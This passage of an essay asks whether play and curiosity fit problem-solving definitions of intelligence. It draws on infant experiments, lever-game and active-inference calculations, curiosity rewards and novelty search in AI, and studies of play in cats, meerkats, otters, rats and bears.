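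1. People who think only as a means to an end stop when they reach the end, and avoid thinking if there is an easier way.
2. Many people go on thinking well past that point because they enjoy it.
3. So a definition that treats intelligence purely as a means leaves out what keeps much human thinking going.

Rao's example of a purely functional intelligence is the sea squirt, which uses its brain when young to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. Human intelligence, by contrast, is autotelic, meaning exercised for its own sake. Rao proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to think interesting thoughts".

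One reply is that a problem-solving definition measures how well someone thinks, so it doesn't need to mention why they think. Rao also grants that the enjoyment of thinking probably evolved because exploration is useful. A curious monkey may die on a risky outing, but its relatives in the troop, who share many of its genes, can benefit from what it discovered. Rao separates motive from function, as James does with his diner, so thinking for pleasure could still be a way of solving problems.

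Rao's own definition has a worse problem, because it equates "interesting" with "enjoyable to think about", so anyone easily amused would count as highly intelligent. Rao adds that interest seems to depend on novelty, which rules out someone who enjoys the same daydream every afternoon, but not someone who enjoys a new and equally silly one each day. Rao also suggests that a mediocre mind that enjoys its thoughts will get more thinking done than a brilliant one that doesn't, which is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

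The observation about stopping is still a good one. Someone who works through geometry for pleasure may do better later if conditions change, and that success would count toward their intelligence under Legg and Hutter's formula. But the formula would not explain why they kept thinking when they already had everything they needed.

### Choosing, dropping and revising goals

Once a player has settled on a game, a problem-solving definition can cover how well she plays it, but it is much less useful for explaining how she chose the game, when she gives it up and how she changes it along the way. Recent work on decision making gives some reason to treat these as separate abilities. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review evidence that people stick to chosen goals, often for longer than seems rational. They argue that this stubbornness saves mental effort,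 shields the goal from distractions and keeps people going when no reward is in sight.

Holton and colleagues also propose that the mind uses separate algorithms for selecting a goal, carrying it out, and comparing it with other sources of reward. If that is right, someone could be excellent at reaching goals but poor at choosing them or letting them go, and the researchers suggest that such differences could bear on mental health. The separation is still a theoretical proposal. It is also not specific to play, since a person who gives up law to train as a nurse has dropped one goal and chosen another without playing.

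Legg and Hutter's formula covers part of this, since an agent can raise its total reward by taking up a smaller goal, such as practising jumps, and dropping it once it stops helping. But in the formula, the environment fixes what counts as reward. If Chu and Schulz are right, a child at play changes that too, and for a few minutes values a lap of the carpet more than a box of stickers. One could answer that the real reward was fun all along. That would explain the child's behaviour only if we could predict what will be fun, and the model of invented games is only a first step towards doing so.

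It is also unclear whether children enjoy the extra difficulty or the freedom to choose it. Chu and Schulz observe that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun, and that children asked what makes an activity play often mention having a choice. They predict that children would run faster for "30 balloop points", which are worth nothing, than for a part that a toy needs, and would rather tidy pencils into a box with a hole in the bottom than into an intact one. Their study did not test these predictions, but a positive result would suggest that children play with rewards as well as with difficulty.

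The arguments from golfers, preschoolers and people who enjoy thinking make a stronger case about human play than about the play of young mammals and birds in general. Crows and monkeys sometimes make things harder for themselves by balancing on unstable branches, but this may train their movements, and Chu and Schulz think that the obstacles animals adopt stay close to each species' usual way of moving. A wrestling kitten may choose very little about how it plays. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu argues that human play is distinguished by the diversity of its goals.

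Chu and Schulz offer a speculative reason why inventing pointless problems might be useful. People who explored only where they expected to gain information would miss discoveries they had no reason to expect, and an arbitrary goal can lead them to such discoveries. They present this as a reason to think play is more than a way of gathering information. But if arbitrary goals are valuable because they lead to unexpected discoveries, a defender of the problem-solving view can count pursuing them as a form of exploration.

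## The case that exploration is problem solving about information

Calling a pursuit "exploration" helps the problem-solving view only if exploring is itself a way of solving problems. A game with two levers shows that it can be. Lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B always pays either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal probability, but the player doesn't know which. B's expected payoff is 0.45, so a player with one pull left should choose A.

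With two pulls, the player can use the result of the first to choose the second. If B pays 0.8, the player pulls it again and finishes with 1.6. If it pays 0.1, the player switches to A and finishes with 0.6. Trying B first therefore earns 1.10 on average, against 1.00 for pulling A twice. On average, the first pull earns 0.05 less than A would, and the second earns 0.15 more. With ten pulls, trying B first earns 6.3 on average, and staying with A earns 5.0.

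This player wants only the payoffs and explores without any liking for novelty. More generally, Wei (2024) notes in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the best strategy for an agent that can't see everything already balances gathering information against collecting rewards, because information helps the agent get later rewards. A goal-based definition of intelligence therefore covers a good deal of exploration without amendment. It is less clear that it covers exploration from which the explorer expects no reward.

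### What a bit is worth

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty that an action brings. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities, such as the outcomes of a coin toss, have an entropy of one bit. Before the first pull of lever B the player's uncertainty is one bit, and afterwards it is zero, so that pull gains one bit. Later pulls of B and all pulls of A gain no information.

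The value of that bit depends on how many pulls the player has left. Wei defines the value of information as the difference in expected reward between an agent that plans to learn and one that plans as if its beliefs would never change, a definition that goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. In the lever game, the bit is worth nothing with one pull left, because the player has no chance to use it. It is worth 0.10 with two pulls left and 1.3 with ten.

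Active inference, the theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, gives information a value of its own. The theory, which also traces goals back to bodily needs, describes an agent's preferences as probabilities, so that a desired outcome is one the agent treats as likely in advance. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total of two terms:

value of an action = expected log probability of the outcome, under the agent's preferences + expected information gain

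*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that if the agent has no preferences, only the second term is left. An active inference agent therefore explores even in a world without rewards, where the player with the levers would have no reason to. *Planning and navigation as active inference* describes a simulated agent that had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze. At first it largely ignored the target and explored nearby places it knew nothing about. By its fourth attempt it took the shortest path.

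Adding the two terms can also make the agent give up reward for useless information. Wei shows how to turn ordinary rewards into preferences, so that the first term equals the reward plus a constant. The theory uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69. On the last pull of the lever game, A then scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45 + 0.69 = 1.14, so the agent pulls B, although it has no pulls left in which to use what it learns. If all the payoffs were a hundred times larger, A would score 50 and B 45.69, and the agent would pull A. Its choice therefore depends on how reward is weighted against information, and nothing in the game sets that weighting.

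Recent work treats this rate as a parameter to tune. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, multiply the information term by a "curiosity coefficient". Too little curiosity makes an agent short-sighted, and too much makes it explore needlessly. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficient curiosity guarantees both sound learning and limited losses. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes a coefficient that falls as the agent resolves the uncertainty that matters to its decisions.

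Wei also shows why an agent might need the extra term. An agent that doesn't foresee its own learning compares 0.45 with 0.50 on every pull and never tries B. A bonus of slightly more than 0.05 for the missing bit is enough to make it try B. On this analysis, a liking for information helps agents that can't plan far ahead find reward they would otherwise miss. Animals presumably can't plan far ahead either, so built-in curiosity could benefit them even though they never work out its purpose.

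### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

An animal or a robot can't compute its information gain exactly, so it needs some sign that it is learning, and surprise is an obvious candidate. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward equal to its prediction error. Such an agent seeks out whatever it predicts worst, which usually works better than exploring at random.

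Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when the agent faces a television showing static. No one can predict the next pattern of dots, so the error stays high and the reward never runs out. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reports that an agent rewarded for surprise does no better than a random one in surroundings like these. Suppose the agent can choose between the static, where its error is always 1, and a puzzle box, where its error starts at 1 and halves with every visit. It earns 10 points from ten visits to the static and about 2 from ten visits to the box, so it chooses the static.

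Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in error, which researchers call learning progress. The first visit to the puzzle box then earns 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on towards a total of 1, while the static earns nothing on average. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, credit the now common version to Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who in 2007 proposed rewarding an agent for how fast its performance is changing. An agent that follows learning progress leaves the box once it has mastered it, and also leaves things it will never master.

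Learning progress is closely related to information gain. For one version of a learning-progress reward, and under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou, An and Du (2025) prove in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. Measuring progress is difficult because a single lucky or unlucky observation can look like a change in skill. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much of the error at each place will never go away, and reward only the error above that level. In a small grid world that mixed predictable squares with random ones, their agent built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for surprise or for visiting new squares.

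Learning progress gives the problem-solving view a partial answer to the argument from invented goals, which left open what makes one self-chosen goal better than another. Lintunen and colleagues explain that designers mostly use learning progress to help an agent choose goals that are moderately difficult for its current skills. A child who can easily jump across one floor tile but not yet six would practise on three or four. This criterion is definite and testable. But it doesn't explain well why the child in Chu and Schulz's experiment went round the spiral five times, since the dots marked the way and the fifth lap was presumably no harder than the first.

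Schmidhuber makes much larger claims for the idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where he suggests that the creativity of artists, dancers and pure mathematicians is a by-product of a drive to find shorter descriptions of what they have observed. He supports this with examples of things people find beautiful, which illustrate the hypothesis but hardly test it.

### A reward for opening empty boxes

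If curiosity is a short cut, something has to build it in, and for animals that would be natural selection. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the reward that would make a simple learning agent most successful. They separated two quantities that designers often treat as one: fitness, their measure of how well an agent's life had gone, and reward, the signal the agent learned from.

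The agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and each open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at every step. Each meal added one point of fitness. The researchers tried about 54,000 ways of assigning rewards to hunger and the state of the boxes, simulated lifetimes with each, and compared the resulting fitness.

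In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward depended on the state of the boxes as well as on eating. A hungry agent lost 0.05 at each step, but only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening a box reduced the penalty even if it was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, and when food appeared they immediately ate at nearly their full rate. Agents rewarded only for eating had learned nothing useful by then.

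The second experiment shows that such a reward has to be finely balanced. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 possible rewards, the best included a small penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Agents did worse with no penalty or a much larger one. Those rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty drank so much that they neglected to eat.

Singh and colleagues searched their list of rewards exhaustively rather than simulating evolution, so the result shows which rewards selection would favour if it could find them, in a world where opening boxes was sure to be useful later. The agents were hungry throughout the foodless half of life, which the researchers liken to a period of play, so they would fail Burghardt's requirement that the animal be at ease. Still, by the same reasoning, wherever a skill takes time to learn and its benefits come late, an agent that enjoys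 the practice will do better than one that waits for the benefits.

### Infants looking for an explanation

Some of the best evidence that information can be a goal comes from babies too young to talk. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-olds events that seemed to break the laws of physics. In the experiment on exploration, 20 infants watched a toy roll behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen came away, half of them saw the toy resting against the wall and half saw it on the far side, as if it had gone through. Another 20 saw a toy pushed along a surface, where the toy either stayed supported or went over the edge without falling.

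Each infant then had a minute with that toy and a new one. Infants who had seen a possible event showed no preference, while those who had seen an impossible one preferred the toy from that event. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. The evidence is limited, with only ten infants in each group, and the result for dropping just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

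Stahl and Feigenson concluded that the infants were testing hypotheses. But the surprise might only have excited them, or they might have been trying to make the strange event happen again. Perez and Feigenson designed a better test in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (2022). They first repeated the wall experiment with 46 infants. In half a minute, infants who had seen the toy apparently pass through the wall spent 3.8 seconds longer on that toy than on a new one. The others divided their time almost equally between the two.

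Twenty more infants saw the same impossible event, but when the experimenter turned the wall round, it had a hole large enough for the toy. These infants did not prefer the toy, and spent 1.6 seconds less on it than on the new one. Another 20 infants in a repeat of the experiment also showed no preference for the toy, though the difference between them and the infants who had seen a solid wall was only marginally significant. Infants who looked longer at the hole were more inclined to take the new toy. Infants looked at the wall with the hole for about as long as others had looked at the solid one, which is some evidence against the possibility that the hole simply distracted them.

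This is close to James's test with the barrier. The experimenter supplied the result by another route, and the infants stopped the behaviour that had been leading towards it. By the thermostat's standard, an explanation was probably the infants' own goal. Suits's golfer, however, refuses the result when a bystander offers it. Offering the result may therefore be a practical way to tell exploring from playing, at least where there is a result to offer.

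### Childhood as a time to explore

The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes a middle view, on which childhood is a protected period of exploration. Because adults feed and guard them, children can learn about the world before they have to support themselves. With the levers, suppose that any pull that yields less than 0.3 means a day without food. An adult with nobody to fall back on may have to stay with A, however many pulls remain. A child whose parents make up the difference can risk trying B, and also has the most pulls left in which to use the result.

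In *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik reports that several studies, some from her own laboratory, found children more exploratory than adults. She describes even babies and toddlers as sophisticated explorers who seek out "just the information they need to learn most effectively". She also includes an inner kind of exploration, in which children come up with unexpected but plausible ideas. For example, a four-year-old who saw a clock high on a bell tower decided someone had put it there so children couldn't reach it and break it.

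On Gopnik's view, childhood as a whole can solve a problem even when a particular game solves none. This explains why a species might do most of its exploring early in life, but not why its young spend so much of that time on play in Hutt's sense, which can get in the way of finding things out.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A player can learn everything about lever B from one pull. After that, a player who wants information should leave it alone, and one who wants reward should pull it again only if it gives 0.8. Simulated agents behave accordingly. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes an experiment in a T-shaped maze where the agent first made a detour to find out which situation it was in, then collected its reward. Over repeated trials, it stopped making this detour.

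Players keep repeating an action long after they have stopped learning from it. Hutt's children investigated the box less as they got to know it, as we would expect if they wanted information, but they kept playing with it. The child with the toy truck had nothing left to learn about the bell by the tenth lap. Repetition is one of Burghardt's criteria for play.

One reply is that the world may have changed since the last look. If each pull of lever B had a one-in-ten chance of switching it between its two payoffs, a player who had just seen the payoff would have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so checking again could make sense. If so, animals should repeat themselves more when their surroundings are unstable and give up on anything that always works the same way. But the children kept ringing Hutt's bell, which always worked the same way.

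Another reply is that the children were improving a skill rather than learning a fact, as theories of play as practice hold. Skills improve slowly, so learning progress could keep someone at a task for weeks. But this reply needs evidence that the children were still improving, because otherwise it would fit any repetition. As Lintunen and colleagues observe, any behaviour describable as maximising some reward can also be described as pursuing a goal, so the description alone proves little.

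The box-opening agents suggest a better explanation. Their reward for opening a box never faded, so they went on opening boxes long after they had learned how. Children might likewise repeat a game because they enjoy the act itself, whether or not they learn anything new. Natural selection could have favoured that enjoyment because of what young animals learn through it. Play would then serve to gather information or build skill without the player trying to do either.

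### Reaching a goal by ignoring it

The lever game and active inference both rest on the assumption that having a goal helps an agent reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found cases where having a goal hinders the agent. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and compared three methods of choosing the parents of each new generation. The ordinary method selected the networks that brought the robot closest to the exit. Novelty search selected the networks whose robots finished somewhere earlier robots had not, regardless of distance from the exit. The third method selected parents at random.

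| Parents chosen for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze, two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Ending near the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

The hard maze had dead ends that led close to the exit. Robots selected for closeness to the exit crowded into them, because the real route first led away from it. Novelty search no longer favored a dead end once a robot had been there. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for selection by closeness.

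Lehman and Stanley still gave novelty search some direction by choosing what counted as new. They chose the robot's final position, which also determines whether it has reached the exit. Novelty search worked about as well when they compared whole paths, recorded at up to 200 points. It also depended on the outer walls. Without two of them, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering across empty ground, and novelty search did not do reliably better than the ordinary method. Seeking novelty works when the possibilities are limited enough that the search runs out of easy ones and has to move on to harder ones.

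The experiment also shows a problem with scoring intelligence by goals. Each run had up to 250,000 trials. Counting the failed runs, random selection used more than two million trials for every success in the hard maze, and novelty search used about 42,000. With random selection as the baseline, Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula gives novelty search a search efficiency of roughly 1.75, while the ordinary method, which was directed at reaching the exit, scores slightly below 0. Novelty search therefore scored higher even though reaching the exit was not its goal. Moving the exit halfway through a run would have redirected the ordinary method but not novelty search.

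This supports Chu and Schulz's suggestion that arbitrary goals can lead people to discoveries they had no reason to expect. But the evidence comes from robots in a maze, where the researchers watched for a robot to reach the exit and then stopped the run. An animal that finds something useful while playing has to recognise that it is useful without such help.

### Evolution's goals and the animal's own

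A defender of the problem-solving view can still say that play serves an evolutionary goal. A kitten wrestles for fun, but wrestling exists because it helped earlier cats survive and breed. If that goal counts as the kitten's own, nearly everything an animal does is problem solving.

Evolution's goal should not count as an agent's own if "goal" keeps the sense it has for a thermostat. The box-opening agents show how the two can differ. The researchers measured fitness, but no agent ever received it as a signal. During the foodless half of life, opening boxes added nothing to fitness, and the agents opened them anyway because they were pursuing their reward. The search through 54,000 candidates had tied that reward to fitness. Singh and colleagues describe evolved rewards as turning distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on behaviour, and only the immediate ones act on the animal.

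This conclusion applies to more than play. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argue that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for an outside reward, and that rewards differ only in how directly they relate to evolutionary success. The taste of food, like the pleasure of a chase, is a stand-in for fitness, though a much closer one. The kitten's goal differs from the function of its play, just as the goal of James's diner differs from the function of eating.

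The infants with the holed wall are different because their behaviour changed when the experimenters changed what the infants knew. Under a problem-solving definition, we can therefore credit the infants themselves with searching for an explanation. When a kitten wrestles, we can credit natural selection with having solved a problem under the same definition, provided that wrestling does make better fighters or brings some other benefit.

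## Whether play has a use or is a by-product

The best-known candidate for such a benefit is practice. In *The Play of Animals* (1896), the German philosopher Karl Groos argued that the instincts of higher animals are unfinished at birth, and that a protected youth gives them time to rehearse before mistakes can do serious harm. He thought animals have a youth so that they can play. If he was right, the problem-solving view can easily account for play, because a kitten's pounces are training and any benefit from them will show in how well it hunts.

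Groos was arguing against the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who in the 1870s had explained play by surplus energy. In his account, a well-fed animal has strength left over after finding food and avoiding enemies, and the abilities it hasn't used for a while become so ready for action that almost anything sets them off. A cat that is fed at home and hasn't hunted that day, for example, will chase a ball of wool. Groos replied that young animals often play until they are exhausted, and that a tired puppy will start again if another dog invites it. He accepted that spare energy makes play more likely, but not that play requires it.

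Both theories predict that a species' play will resemble its serious activities, and it does. In *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007), the zoologist Lynda Sharpe notes that lion cubs stalk and pounce while antelope fawns gallop. Bateson adds that cats have playful versions of fighting and catching prey, but none of grooming or urinating. Groos could say that animals don't need a safe way to practice grooming. Spencer could say that a well-fed kitten grooms and urinates every day, so those abilities never go unused. But only Groos's theory predicts that an animal that has played little will be worse at something as an adult.

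Burghardt has revived Spencer's idea as surplus resource theory, in which energy is only one of the resources. The animal also needs time and safety, which young mammals and birds usually get from their parents, as well as a varied way of life and enough boredom to make stimulation welcome. A comparison by the neuroscientist Sergio Pellis in Knowable Magazine fits this theory. Howler monkeys spend so long digesting their fibrous food that they rarely play, unlike the fruit-eating spider monkeys that live alongside them. Burghardt thinks that play may start as a by-product of these circumstances, with no benefit to the animal, and that later generations may come to depend on it to stay in condition or to develop normally. His theory therefore explains when animals play but leaves open whether a given species benefits.

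Play could also be a by-product of a particular useful behaviour rather than of general abundance. The primatologist Jean-Baptiste Leca, who studies macaques that play with stones, suggests that many animals have an innate need to explore because exploring can lead to food, and that this need also leads to play in animals with enough brain power and spare time. Leca has seen no sign that playing with stones teaches macaques to crack nuts with them. Natural selection could not easily remove such play without also weakening the need to explore that helps animals find food, so the play could last indefinitely without being useful.

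Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) found in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* that wild meerkats play more when given extra food. This doesn't settle whether play has a use or is a by-product. The result fits Spencer and Burghardt's view that play depends on a surplus, which the food supplies, but it also fits Groos's view that play is practice, since a hungry pup does well to put off practice until it has eaten.

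### What play costs

A useless habit can persist if it doesn't reduce an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, so it matters how much time and energy play takes. In a comment on her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), Sharpe says that young mammals spend about 3 to 8% of their time playing. Play takes about 1% of the energy used each day in white-tailed deer, 2% in pronghorn antelope and 4 to 9% in cats. She points out that nobody can say which amounts are too small to matter. The pronghorn study indicated that fawns would have been 7% larger at weaning if the energy they used in play had gone into growth. In meerkats, at least, size matters a good deal, because pups that are bigger than their siblings become better foragers and are more likely to breed.

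The danger of play may matter more than the energy it uses. South American fur seal pups spend about 6% of their time playing, but about 22 of the 26 pups that a researcher saw sea lions catch were playing. If play were as safe as the pups' other activities, that number would have been one or two. Some of the excess could be due to where pups play, since pups on land are presumably safer from sea lions. But Bateson reports that even among pups in the sea, sea lions were much more likely to kill those that were playing.

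Biologists usually infer that play must bring a benefit large enough to outweigh such losses. But a by-product of a very useful trait can also cause heavy losses. If curiosity saves more pups than it kills, selection will keep it despite the deaths. The losses do make it harder to believe that play is a harmless by-product, and so does evidence from house mice. They hardly ever play, although Sharpe mentions that researchers have bred a highly playful strain. Playfulness is therefore heritable, and a small rodent can evidently manage with very little of it. If play brought rats no benefit, selection could probably have made them play less, as mice do.

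### Kittens, meerkats and otters

The plainest prediction of Groos's theory is that young predators should hunt better if they have played at hunting. Caro tested this in *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation* (1980) by comparing cats raised with toys and cats raised without them. The two groups were equally good at catching mice, according to *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, Sharpe's review of the evidence in Scientific American. She also cites a 1954 study in which kittens wore goggles that distorted their vision so that they couldn't see to play, but still grew up to catch mice as well as other cats. The young grasshopper mice that played most were no better at subduing crickets, and researchers got the same result with coyote pups and larger prey.

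Caro's doctoral thesis suggests why toys made no difference. Cats caught prey better as adults if they had met prey as kittens, and better still if their mother had been there. But experience with one kind of prey hardly helped them with another. If hunting one animal is poor training for hunting another, playing with a toy can't be expected to be good training for hunting mice. Cats also improved with experience as adults, and some kittens that hunted badly grew into competent hunters, so a head start from toys could have vanished before the cats were tested. And kittens without toys can still play, for example by pouncing on their mother's tail. The experiment is good evidence that toys don't teach cats to hunt, but much weaker evidence that kittens gain nothing from play.

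In *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) looked for the benefits of playing with others. She followed 45 wild meerkat pups in the Kalahari, from eight litters in eight groups, from infancy into adult life. The animals that won dominance had played no more often as youngsters than the litter-mates they defeated, and had been no more successful in their play-fights. Practice at fighting would be expected to help, because a meerkat usually has to win serious fights to become dominant, and the dominant pair produces about 80% of a group's pups.

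She also tested whether play makes meerkats friendlier. Between four and ten weeks of age, pups fight for a place beside an adult handing out food, so she followed each pup and recorded what happened whenever another came within a metre. Favourite playmates attacked each other as often as pups that rarely played together, even within ten minutes of a game. Playful meerkats did no more babysitting than less playful ones and stayed no longer with the group. In one litter, a pup called Mimi played twice as often as her brother Bandit, but Bandit became the most dedicated babysitter. Meerkats that eventually left home had played no more with the companions they left with than with comparable animals that did not go with them.

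Sharpe concluded that play probably doesn't serve these purposes in any mammal, since meerkats had so much to gain from them. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one species. Her study also relied on natural differences between pups, because she couldn't stop some of them from playing. She argues that a negative result is more informative than a positive one, which could always have some other cause. But other causes can also hide a benefit. If poor fighters played more and caught up as a result, play would show no relation to later success.

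Captive otters often lie back and pass a stone rapidly between their forepaws. Asian small-clawed otters make similar movements when they extract food from crabs and shellfish, so *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (2020) tested whether juggling is practice for this skill. The researchers expected Asian small-clawed otters that juggled more to be better at extracting food. They observed 50 otters at three British sites for about 12 hours each, recording what each otter was doing every three minutes. They then gave each group up to 20 minutes to get minced meat out of screw-top medicine bottles, tennis balls with a hole cut in them, and the gaps between Duplo bricks.

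The small-clawed otters solved 59 of 88 puzzles. Six smooth-coated otters, a species that mainly eats fish, solved 6 of 17. How much an otter juggled did not predict whether it solved a puzzle or how long it took. This result was again a correlation, and the puzzles were an imperfect measure of skill. Keen jugglers spent longer handling them, some smooth-coated otters broke one open and then kept playing with it instead of eating the meat, and many of the oldest otters had arthritis. The researchers thought it was too early to reject the idea that juggling helps with foraging.

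Their other observations fit the rival theories better. Outdoors, otters juggled more when they had not eaten for two hours, which suggests that juggling is misdirected foraging, a by-product of looking for food. Camera footage from one den showed no such difference. If hunger does cause the juggling, some of it may not be play by Burghardt's criteria. Otters over 11 years old also juggled a lot. The researchers suggest that these otters had energy and time to spare because they were no longer raising young, as surplus resource theory would predict. But all the old otters lived at the same park, so something about the park could be responsible.

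The evidence that pretend play benefits children is also weak. Angeline Lillard and her colleagues reviewed the research in 2013 and found no consistent advantage for playful children in problem-solving, creativity, intelligence or social skills. If play does train a general ability to solve problems, the effect has been surprisingly hard to detect in humans, the species that plays most elaborately.

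### Bears, squirrels and rats

The best evidence from the wild that play benefits an animal comes from brown bears in Alaska. Robert and Johanna Fagen recorded how much the cubs in 11 families played and tracked their survival. According to Bateson, cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to be alive at the end of their second, and the association lasted into the years when they became independent. The amount of play accounted for 35% of the variation in survival. Healthy, well-fed cubs presumably play more and also survive better, but the association remained after the Fagens controlled for the cubs' condition, the supply of salmon before and after birth, and characteristics of the mother.

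The bear result is still a correlation, from a small number of families. Bateson grants that the less playful cubs may have been less healthy from the start in some way nobody measured. He says the same of feral horses. Foals that played more survived better and were in better condition as yearlings, even though their mothers had weaned them earlier. Belding's ground squirrels are a third species with a positive result. The more playful young were better at balancing along a horizontal stick, and the females among them reared more offspring in their first breeding season. Play might have improved the squirrels' balance, but nobody knows how it would help a bear. Bateson suggests that it may make cubs more resistant to stress or disease during the winter.

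Only an experiment can rule out hidden differences in health, and the most informative experiments have used rats. From day 20 to day 50 of life, when rats play most, Dorothy Einon and Michael Potegal kept young rats in pairs, alone, or alone except for an hour of play-fighting a day. All the rats then lived in small groups. At 80 to 100 days old, each spent ten minutes in the home cage of another adult, which might attack it. After an attack, the rats that had not played stayed motionless for longer than those in the other two groups. They were not generally more fearful, and they reacted no more strongly to a pinch with forceps.

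Rearing a rat alone deprives it of warmth, touch and company as well as play. In *Meerkats At Play*, Sharpe objects that investigators have found it impossible to stop young mammals playing without disrupting their lives so badly that nobody can interpret the results. The rats given an hour of play a day are a partial answer to this objection, because they were alone for the other 23 hours and still turned out normal. But that hour also gave them company. In other experiments, which Sharpe describes in her article for Scientific American, young rats grew up with companions that would not play because they were drugged. These rats also coped badly as adults when a social encounter turned tense. Drugged companions don't behave normally, but together the two designs make lack of play the most likely cause.

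Pellis suspects that young rodents need only a little play to develop normally, and that play beyond this threshold brings no further benefit. This could reconcile these experiments with the failures. If the threshold for meerkats were ten minutes a day, a pup that played for twenty minutes would do as well as one that played for forty, and only a pup that played for less than ten would suffer. Even the shy pup that Sharpe calls a non-player played half as much as Mimi, so her study may have included no animal below the threshold. The bears and ground squirrels fit this idea less well, because more play went with more success across the ordinary range of play.

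Play seems to make rats somewhat steadier under pressure, which is a different benefit from the rehearsal Groos had in mind. In 2005 Sharpe thought the most likely function of play was to promote the growth of the cerebral cortex, but by 2011 her best guess was that it prepares the body's response to stress. Bateson favours a different idea, that play helps an animal escape from mediocre solutions, as a climber on a minor peak must go down before climbing a higher one. He cites a small experiment from 1945 in which a chimpanzee that had played with sticks solved a problem requiring them, while chimpanzees without that experience failed. If this happens often, play contributes directly to problem solving, but a single chimpanzee is weak evidence that it does.

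### How much slack animals have

The search for a benefit assumes that behaviour with drawbacks needs a justification. The participant in the Thoughtforms Life discussion who complained that "play" implies hard work the rest of the time also rejected this assumption. He was apparently the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The automatic transcript does not label the speaker, but Levin calls on "Blaze" just before he begins, and another participant later credits the argument to "Blaise".

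He argues that a living thing has to keep going, which is a much weaker requirement than doing as well as possible. Competition is often mild, and organisms support one another: "There are many things that create lunches for each other." Most organisms therefore have slack, meaning they can behave in many different ways and still survive. Play then needs no special explanation, any more than humming does. When another speaker objected that play uses energy and that selection should act against waste, he answered that such small differences in energy could not affect whether anyone survives.

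That answer is too quick, because a disadvantage too small to kill any particular animal can still matter over many generations. Suppose two lines of antelope start out equally common, but one plays and leaves 1% fewer offspring per generation as a result. After 100 generations there will be only 37 players for every 100 non-players, and after 500 there will be fewer than one. In very small populations, chance can outweigh an effect like this. Play also may not reduce the number of offspring at all, if it uses only food that an animal can neither store nor turn into growth. But the pronghorn estimate suggests that fawns had other uses for the energy, and fur seal pups died as a result of playing. The slack argument is more convincing for well-fed adults and captive animals than for the wild young that do most of the playing.

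Slack also doesn't explain which animals play, or how. House mice don't wrestle as rats do, even when they are well fed and in a safe cage.

One participant, addressed as Jacob, gave an example of behaviour becoming more varied when selection relaxes. The white-rumped munia is a small finch whose wild song is highly characteristic of the species. Under domestication its song became much more varied, and researchers on the evolution of language have taken this as evidence that constraints on the wild bird had kept its song uniform. Jacob called the result play "across evolutionary time".

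The munia supports the claim that easier conditions can lead to more variety, but that variety may still be useful. Once predators and hunger no longer matter, females that prefer varied songs could drive the change. Varied singing is also not necessarily play, because a male that sings to attract a mate is doing something functional, however elaborate the song. The change in the munia took generations, whereas a meerkat pup plays more within days of getting extra food. Relaxed selection and being well fed are different conditions, so evidence about the effects of one does not establish the effects of the other.

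### What a benefit would say about the player

If further experiments showed that play makes rats steadier adults, a problem-solving definition could account for play by testing the rats later, since their scores would already include whatever play had contributed. Play would then be a cause of intelligence, like good food, and the definition would not need to count the playing itself. A benefit found today would not quite prove that evolution kept play for that reason, because animals can benefit by accident from something that evolved for another purpose or for none. For example, a dog gets plenty of exercise from chasing tennis balls, but Pellis explains the chasing as a way of repeatedly triggering the brain's reward system.

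We could infer even less about the rat's motive from the benefit. If rats played to gain steadiness, they should ease off once they had played enough to gain it. Pellis's threshold suggests that they instead keep wrestling well past the point where he thinks the benefit runs out.

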